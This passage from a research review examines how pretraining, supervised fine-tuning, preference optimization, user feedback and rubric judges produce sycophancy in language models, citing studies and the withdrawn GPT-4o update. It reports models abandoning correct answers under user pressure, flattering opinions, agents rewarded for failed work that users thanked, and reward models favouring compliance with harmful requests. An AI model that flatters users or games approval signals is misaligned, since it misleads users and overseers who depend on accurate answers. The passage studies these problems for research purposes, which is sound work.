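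Real models behaved similarly. Post-training (everything after the base model) made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The released models therefore flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, although they gave the suggestion no less weight.

### What base models already do

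Every base model showed deference. For example, a professor's statement moved base models further than the same statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons on each dataset and found that the released models ranked the suggestions in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of the shift toward a suggested answer comes from the mention of that answer and has little to do with trust in the speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't claim that B is correct, yet it shifted models' answers at least half as much as the professor's statement did. In base models, a claim by the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to this effect, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units.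 In the released Llama models, including Tülu 3, the added effect stayed close to that in their base model.

Capitulation followed a different pattern. To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by firmness, then sent the bare objection. Base models gave up at most 20 percent of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. (The base version of OLMo 2 is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter.)

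Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both already capitulated after SFT. In all five groups, Tülu 3 gave up its answers most often at that stage, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the released model.

Models yielded even more when the objection named an alternative. With "I think the answer is B" as the follow-up message, post-trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. After SFT, OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. Tülu 3 changed between a third and three quarters of its firmest answers, depending on the training stage. But the Llama base model that Tülu 3 starts from already changed about half, so SFT can't be the only cause. Qwen2.5 changed about a quarter of its firmest answers after post-training, fewer than before.

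These results can't be traced to a single data source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that Tülu 3's SFT stage used about 939,000 examples. The sizes in the dataset names suggest that WildChat supplied roughly 100,000 of them, just over a tenth, and that persona-based sets supplied at least a quarter, mostly mathematics. The rest included safety prompts, converted academic tasks and the human-written sets No Robots and OpenAssistant. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues break down the data for OLMo 2.

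### Wrong claims, opinions and advice

Yang and colleagues followed three open models through training with three other tests. In one, a user insists on a wrong answer to a mathematics or medical question that the model had answered correctly. In another, the user describes their views and asks the model to choose between two opinions, where agreement half the time would be neutral. The last measures how often advice comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages of sycophantic replies in the base model, after SFT and in the finished model:

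| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Gives face-saving advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

Echoing and face-saving had mostly developed by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although SmolLM3 had started echoing opinions during an extra training stage before SFT.

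The top row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, because base models accepted wrong answers more often than SFT models did, but the two tests differ. Every challenge in Yang and colleagues' test names a wrong answer, and half of the challenges come before the question, so the score combines deference with capitulation. When the challenge came after the answer, the prompt for base models also ended with "Revised Answer:", which encourages a change. Base models also hold their answers less firmly, so the same pressure changes their answers more often.

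The average also hides opposite changes in the two subjects:

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, after SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

SFT made all three models better at defending an arithmetic answer and worse at defending a medical fact, though Olmo 3's change on medicine is within the margin of error. One likely reason is that the SFT data contains a lot of worked mathematics, which would make the models firmer in that subject, but Yang and colleagues did not measure firmness.

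Yang and colleagues also tested how models respond when the user's correction is right. When an SFT model had got a medical question wrong and the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it about 85 percent of the time. It accepted wrong answers 80 to 87 percent of the time. On medical questions, then, these models responded to the user's disagreement, and it made almost no difference whether the user was right.

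The advice scores are harder to interpret as sycophancy. Among coherent replies to open-ended requests for advice, the share that comforted the user rose during SFT from 44 to 65 percent in Tülu 3 and from 47 to 84 percent in Olmo 3. Replies written by people did so 19 percent of the time. But a sympathetic opening sentence is sycophantic only when the user needed to hear something else, and it is partly a matter of style, which student models copy easily, as Feuer and Hegde found with formatting.

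Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is not the main cause of sycophancy. But they concede that stronger models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. A student model could therefore learn sycophancy purely by imitating a teacher model that had learned it from human approval.

However, imitation seems to pass on less sycophancy than training on preference pairs does. In an Olmo 3 experiment reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, DPO made the SFT model more sycophantic. Fine-tuning the same SFT model on only the preferred replies produced less than half that increase.

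### What logs and synthetic sets could teach

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the chatbot answers Canberra, and the user writes "I thought it was Sydney." A student model trained on this log learns to give in if the chatbot apologised and agreed, and to keep its correct answer if the chatbot explained that Sydney is only the largest city.

Even a log from a sensible chatbot can teach a model to give in when users object. For example, users might object to 100 answers, of which 70 are wrong and 30 are right. If the chatbot retracts all 70 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the log contains 80 retractions and 20 refusals to retract. A student model trained on this log can learn to retract the wrong answers if it knows enough to recognise them. Otherwise, it can best imitate the log by retracting about 80 percent of the time, whether or not the first answer was right.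 A small student trained on a large teacher's conversations is especially likely to lack the knowledge it needs.

Real conversations also contain far more support for users' values than resistance to them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement rather than mainly facts, and had Claude classify how it had responded to the values the user expressed. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 percent of these conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6 percent, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 5.4 percent. In most of the remaining third, the user expressed no clear values.

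Huang and colleagues also counted how often Claude expressed the same value as the user, such as authenticity. Among conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude did so in 20.1 percent of those where it was supportive, 15.3 percent of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2 percent of those where it strongly resisted. They leave open whether this echoing is sycophancy or a suitable response. Someone who wants a clear, efficient answer should usually get one, so support alone is weak evidence of sycophancy.

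Claude rarely resisted users strongly, and did so mostly when they wanted harmful or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. A student model trained on these conversations would get some practice at refusing such requests, but telling an honest user that they have misremembered a fact is a different skill. The researchers acknowledge that having Claude judge its own conversations may have biased the figures.

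Since Alpaca's synthetic users never object, any effect that such single-turn sets have on capitulation must come from generalisation. A model fine-tuned only on cooperative answers to instructions might treat an objection as another instruction. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM model repeated users' opinions 26 percent more often after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. They proposed a similar explanation, that the tuning data may not have taught the model to tell an opinion from an instruction.

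Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of data. They took the average difference in a model's activations between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the replies in each training set point in that direction. Zero is the average for all the training data they scored. The scale differs between the two models, so only scores in the same column are comparable:

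| Dataset | Score in Olmo 3 | Score in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-based school mathematics | +0.168 | +0.072 |
| Persona-based advanced mathematics | +0.065 | −0.016 |
| WildChat | +0.041 | +0.008 |
| OpenAssistant | −0.016 | −0.020 |

Sycophancy scores may partly reflect tone. Synthetic data scores higher than logs, and both score higher than human writing. But the highest-scoring set for each model consists of word problems, such as one about what Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his children to the pool, where there is nobody to flatter. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring sets tend to feature named people and cheerful words.

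The ranking is also unstable in Tülu 3. When the researchers scored the same data with the base model instead of the finished one, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18. The two mathematics sets, both built from personas, also fall on opposite sides of WildChat, so a dataset's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether its prompts are synthetic.

A proper test would fine-tune one copy of a base model on a chat log, a second on a synthetic set, and a third on the log's prompts with new replies from the synthetic set's teacher model. It would then send each copy correct and incorrect objections to its answers.

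### Synthetic data written to reduce sycophancy

Developers can also write the missing examples themselves. Wei and colleagues wanted to teach a model that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion of it. They took labelled texts from 17 public datasets and turned each text and its label into a true or false claim. For example, if the film review "this movie is great" was labelled positive, a program could produce the true claim that its sentiment is positive or the false claim that it is not.

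The program then put the claim into a fixed template in which an imaginary professor gives a name, age and university, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks whether the model agrees. In one example, a 69-year-old linguist at Stanford disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and the target reply is that the claim is correct. The professors were only sometimes right, so a model that always agreed or always disagreed with them would not have matched all the target replies.

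Before training, the researchers tested each model on the claims from 100,000 examples, with the professors' opinions removed, and dropped every example whose claim the model got wrong. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the right answers appear to agree with the user at random, so it can't learn that truth outweighs opinion. A small student model that learns from logged objections has the same problem.

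The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained instruction-tuned PaLM models on the mixture for 1,000 steps. The models then repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7 to 10 percent less often. The researchers also tested absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, models rejected these when the user gave no opinion but tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them in both cases. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accepted every false sum even when no user had endorsed it, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing. Without the filter, a 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically.

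*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) describes synthetic conversations designed to make an assistant less likely to give in to users. In them, the assistant keeps its first answer if it was correct, and apologises and revises it if it was wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on these conversations significantly reduced sycophancy. However, the training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the result shows little about other kinds of conversation.

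A newer comparison found a larger drop in sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions with ChatGPT's help and asked each one with and without the user's opinion. Their sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the answer changed. They applied Wei and colleagues' approach to SmolLM3 3B, training it to give the correct answer to both versions of 800 questions. On 100 held-out questions, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.01, and accuracy when the user's opinion was included rose by 22 percentage points.

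The researchers meant this as a baseline for their own method, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no correct answers. Their method lowered the score to 0.04 and used about 85 times as much computation. The synthetic data was therefore the better choice on this test when correct answers were available.

### Does the improvement carry over to conversation?

Some evidence suggests that the lesson generalises. Wei and colleagues' data contained no arithmetic or questions of opinion, yet most of their models improved on both. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, the improvement held, with a score of 0.02, when a different system prompt also asked the model to predict how other people would answer. The pinpoint tuning from *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, which adjusts only a small part of the network, scored 0.03 with the original instructions but 0.19 with the new ones.

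All of these are still close to the training data. The false sums came with the same kind of introduction from a professor and the same choice between "Agree" and "Disagree". The true-or-false test puts the user's opinion in the same message as the question, so it measures deference. Yao and colleagues found that deference and capitulation arise at different stages of training, so a method that reduces deference may not reduce capitulation. Mytsyk and colleagues ran five-turn tests in which the user keeps pushing, but only on models trained with their own method, and those tests also forced the model to choose between fixed answers.

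Requests for advice are even less like the synthetic training data. Someone who asks for praise for a weak business plan has not made a claim the model can mark true or false. Training on one-line answers gives a model no examples of how to say kindly that the plan will fail, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce face-saving advice much. None of these experiments with synthetic data measured open-ended replies.

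A model that ignores users altogether can also score well on some of these tests because it never drops a correct answer, but it never corrects a mistake either. In the medical results from Yang and colleagues, SFT models accepted right and wrong corrections about equally often. These results suggest that a successful treatment should make models accept right corrections more often than wrong ones, rather than just change their answers less often.

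## Learning from users' reactions and from automated judges

Supervised fine-tuning on a chat log trains a model to copy every reply, even one the user complains about in the next message. Such complaints are a form of user feedback, as are votes and thumbs-up ratings. Three recent methods train on users' follow-up messages, and all three raised models' scores on chat benchmarks. Two of them relied heavily on automatic judges to decide which replies were better. People sometimes approve of replies they should not, so a model trained on approval could learn to flatter. The evidence for this is weaker than often assumed and varies greatly depending on who is judging.

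### How often users react

Liu and colleagues distinguish praise from four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points it out and says how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. Three teams have estimated how common feedback is in WildChat, with very different results. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 percent gave no feedback on the previous reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, and their figures imply that 36 percent of follow-ups were new attempts with feedback and under 2 percent were praise. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine in ten follow-ups.

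Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define feedback and which messages they sample. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as negative feedback, and nearly half of the messages they labelled came from the fifth turn or later. By then, most users who are still writing want something improved. Jin and colleagues found that feedback makes up 83 percent of user messages after the fifth turn.

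Automatic labelling adds errors. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their fully labelled conversations, it found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback. Peng and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate in a check of 200 messages.

Silence is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with signals such as copying a reply, which occur only if the user is pleased and also bothers to act:

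$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{pleased}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{pleased})$$

Suppose 60 percent of users are pleased with the reply they get, and 5 percent of those users copy it. Users then copy only 3 percent of replies, and a developer who treated the other 97 percent as failures would be wrong about most of them.

### Rewriting a reply after a correction

Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. If a user asks for advice, gets a vague answer and writes "Could you provide more details?", a classifier identifies this message as feedback and the model rewrites its earlier reply to address it. A language model also summarises the user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes answers with statistics. An existing reward model scores both replies, and RLHI drops the pair if the rewrite scores lower. A second filter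 removes other low-quality pairs.

DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs to prefer the rewrite to the original. The loss is the usual DPO loss, except that every probability is conditioned on the persona as well as the conversation.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To avoid training it on GPT's output, they kept WildChat's user messages and had Llama write new replies. Some of the users' complaints may therefore refer to faults in GPT's replies that Llama's don't have.

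A control experiment shows how much the users' feedback contributed. In it, the model wrote its new replies without seeing either the old reply or the complaint. The first column of results gives how often OpenAI's o3, simulating the user, chose the model's reply over the original ChatGPT one:

| Training | Chosen over ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
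| New replies without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

On the two standard benchmarks, nearly all of the gain came without the feedback. The feedback mattered more in the test that simulated individual users, where it accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. Removing the filters had a larger effect, cutting the gain on user-based tests from 23.4 points to 2.5.

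For requests that drew no follow-up, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 replies and gave the reward model the user's persona to help it choose the best and worst. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 77.9, but the same procedure without personas reached 77.0. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the reward model, which had learned what counts as a good reply from ordinary preference data.

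Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SFT. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts, then fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on them. These are the results for WildChat prompts:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
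| Prompts that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that addressed the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. This makes sense because the student sees the first request without the later complaint. If the user asked for a chart and only later for axis labels, the student learns to add things nobody requested.

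### A reward model trained on follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to train a reward model, which can score replies to prompts that no user has commented on. They had gpt-oss-120b sort each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, on the theory that a user who asks for more is reasonably happy. They also reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they came close to praise on the same topic. They discarded the other neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

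Each example consists of the conversation, a reply and a score y from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction. The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about the input: whether y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. With K = 4 levels, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward is the score the model expects:

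$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} P(y>k\mid x)$$

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This method assumes that the levels have an order, such as rejection below correction, but it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7 on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8 for the best of eight conventional reward models. This part tests whether a reward model picks the right answer when the wrong one has the more appealing style. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 and the best conventional model scored 95.1. Peng and colleagues then used their model for online DPO, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote eight replies to each prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair. Llama's AlpacaEval score then rose from 33.1 to 41.3. Jin and colleagues reported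 a starting score of 20.9 for the same Llama model, so the gains in the two papers are not comparable.

The most important safety result concerns refusals. Some WildChat users complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check negative feedback for such cases, which led them to correct about 572 labels. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without this correction:

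| RM-Bench safety test | With corrected labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a refusal above compliance with a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Ranks a helpful answer above a refusal of a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model favoured compliance almost regardless of the request, but the correction also made it penalise helpful answers to harmless requests more often.

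The 572 labels are only 0.3 percent of the data, but they may provide much of its information about refusals. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the WildChat replies they sampled were refusals. At that rate, 186,000 examples would include fewer than 1,900 refusals.

Praise can mislead a reward model in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that, in both WildChat and LMSYS, prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. They read examples and saw users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Peng and colleagues' check covers only negative feedback, so praise for a successful jailbreak could still count as satisfaction.

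### Distilling the model's own hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses neither rewrites nor a reward model. The method is based on the observation that a model can often identify what to change once it is given the user's reaction. The same model therefore serves as both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher is also given the user's next message.

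In one of their examples, the user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then objects: "I said YES or NO only." The researchers place the objection in the prompt, describe it as a future user message, and ask the model to use it as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the researchers calculate how likely each token of the old answer has become. For token i of reply y, with conversation x and follow-up o, the training signal is:

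$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}, \qquad p_i^{\text{before}} = \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}), \qquad p_i^{\text{after}} = \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})$$

The words after "YES" become less likely in hindsight. If the probability of the comma fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its signal would be −2.3, and training would make the model less likely to write it. A positive signal makes a token more likely. Equivalently, training moves the model towards its own hindsight version, which stays fixed during each update:

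$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

When the follow-up is about something else, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes. The method therefore doesn't need a separate step to pick out the follow-ups that contain feedback.

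Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback. As a check, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random:

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
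| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and random conversations produced gains less than half as large. The difference between SDPO and imitation is much larger. For Qwen3-4B, SDPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while SFT on the logged replies from the selected conversations lowered it to 18.9. SFT trained Qwen to copy GPT replies that were worse than what it could already write.

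None of these benchmarks measures sycophancy, which is a particular concern with SDPO. In the earlier example, the user thought that Australia's capital was Sydney. If the model tends to defer to the user, "Canberra" becomes less likely in hindsight, and training then penalises the correct answer even though nobody has objected to it. The template puts the user's message before the answer. The models that Yao and colleagues tested deferred less often with this order than after an objection, but they still sometimes did. An instruction to use the message as a guide could make deference more common.

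Making the model defer less to users, so that it ignores the mistaken remark about Sydney, may also make it learn less from genuine corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that prompts and other simple measures that made models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept well-supported information. The two effects correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones.

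SDPO can also adapt a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, further training soon reversed what the model had learned. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in this way, since SDPO learns from harmless and malicious feedback alike.

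### Thanks for failed work

Even a system that reads reactions correctly can learn the wrong thing from them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models do shopping and customer-service tasks for simulated users by day, then trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction.

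The first version of this judge was trained mainly on Peng and colleagues' labelled data, and it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version was trained on a wider mix of data, but it also counted polite remarks from users who had given up as praise, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. For two weeks, four of the five models trained on its judgments stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. They later declined, which Kongsilp links to having too few examples to learn from.

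Interpreting reactions more accurately would not have solved the problem in the customer-service tasks, because the customers could not see whether the agent had done the job. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Simulated users may be more polite than real ones, but real users have the same problem whenever they can't check an answer. Someone who doesn't know that a business plan is weak may sincerely thank a chatbot for praising it.

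### Early evidence that approval teaches flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known early case that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted which reply the human rater had chosen:

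$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is that feature's weight. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 ranked a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. When the truthful reply explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it to the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The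 test was deliberately severe, since each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the preference model. But when Sharma and colleagues instead sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest preference model score, two of the three forms they measured fell. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences could not be its only source.

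Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. Suppose the user holds a false belief, and a share p of the model's replies already agree with it. Under weak optimization, with β as the penalty from PPO, the change in that share is approximately:

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

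The two r̄ terms are the average rewards for replies that agree with the user and for replies that correct the user. If p is 0.20, β is 0.1 and agreement gets 0.02 more reward, agreement rises to about 23 percent. If correction gets more reward, agreement falls. If the model already almost never agrees, weak optimization changes little.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and correcting replies did on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement earned more, and less sycophantic on the others.

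### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

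The same kind of approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released it. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

This is the best-known case in which user approval appears to have made a deployed chatbot more sycophantic. It is limited evidence of cause because several things changed at once, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company gave no results for a version without the thumbs signal.

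### Three sets of human preferences

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) made the broadest comparison of human preference data in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so confirming a correct claim doesn't count. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 replies, the model matched the majority of three human raters 92 percent of the time.

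They applied it to three datasets. The votes in Chatbot Arena come from visitors to the website that also produced LMSYS-Chat-1M. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment asks annotators in five countries to choose among four replies, with the aim of studying differences in values. The gap below is how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

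| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties account for the difference between the first two datasets. When the replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. A preference of 59 to 41 is real but modest, and some of it is justified because many users' claims are correct. The gaps for particular kinds of claim are more informative:

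| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The bottom row differs across the three columns, which suggests that human approval doesn't always teach flattery. Arena's voters strongly favoured replies that validated an invalid moral claim, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured replies that didn't. Some categories in the study have only about 100 pairs, which gives a gap a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Arena's gap is too large to be chance even at that size, but the true gaps in the other two columns could easily be zero.

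Higher stakes didn't have a consistent effect either. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

These gaps describe the preferred replies but don't show why people preferred them. An agreeable reply may also be clearer or more complete. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the simple gap doesn't adjust for other features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

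### Judges with written rubrics

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against a rubric. To test whether this avoids sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from thousands of values derived from Huang and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. They picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one favouring its opposite.

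Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy, though the instructions to Claude did not mention it. The social harmony rubric gave higher scores to replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". This is a synthetic version of a human rater's bias, except that anyone can read it before training begins.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately on each rubric with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes a group of replies to each prompt and the judge scores them. Each reply's advantage depends on how its score rᵢ compares with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ, with a small ε to prevent division by zero:

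$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, even a slight but consistent preference for agreement can have a strong influence when the replies are otherwise equally good. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on more than 3,000 messages written to invite agreement:

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
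| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 36.93% |

The difference between emphasising and suppressing a value grew steadily from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points. Emphasising a value added about 2 points compared with a neutral judge. The remaining third of the difference came from the suppressing rubrics, which reduced agreement below the neutral level. When the researchers instead chose 20 values at random, some differences were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

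### Users, annotation instructions or judges?

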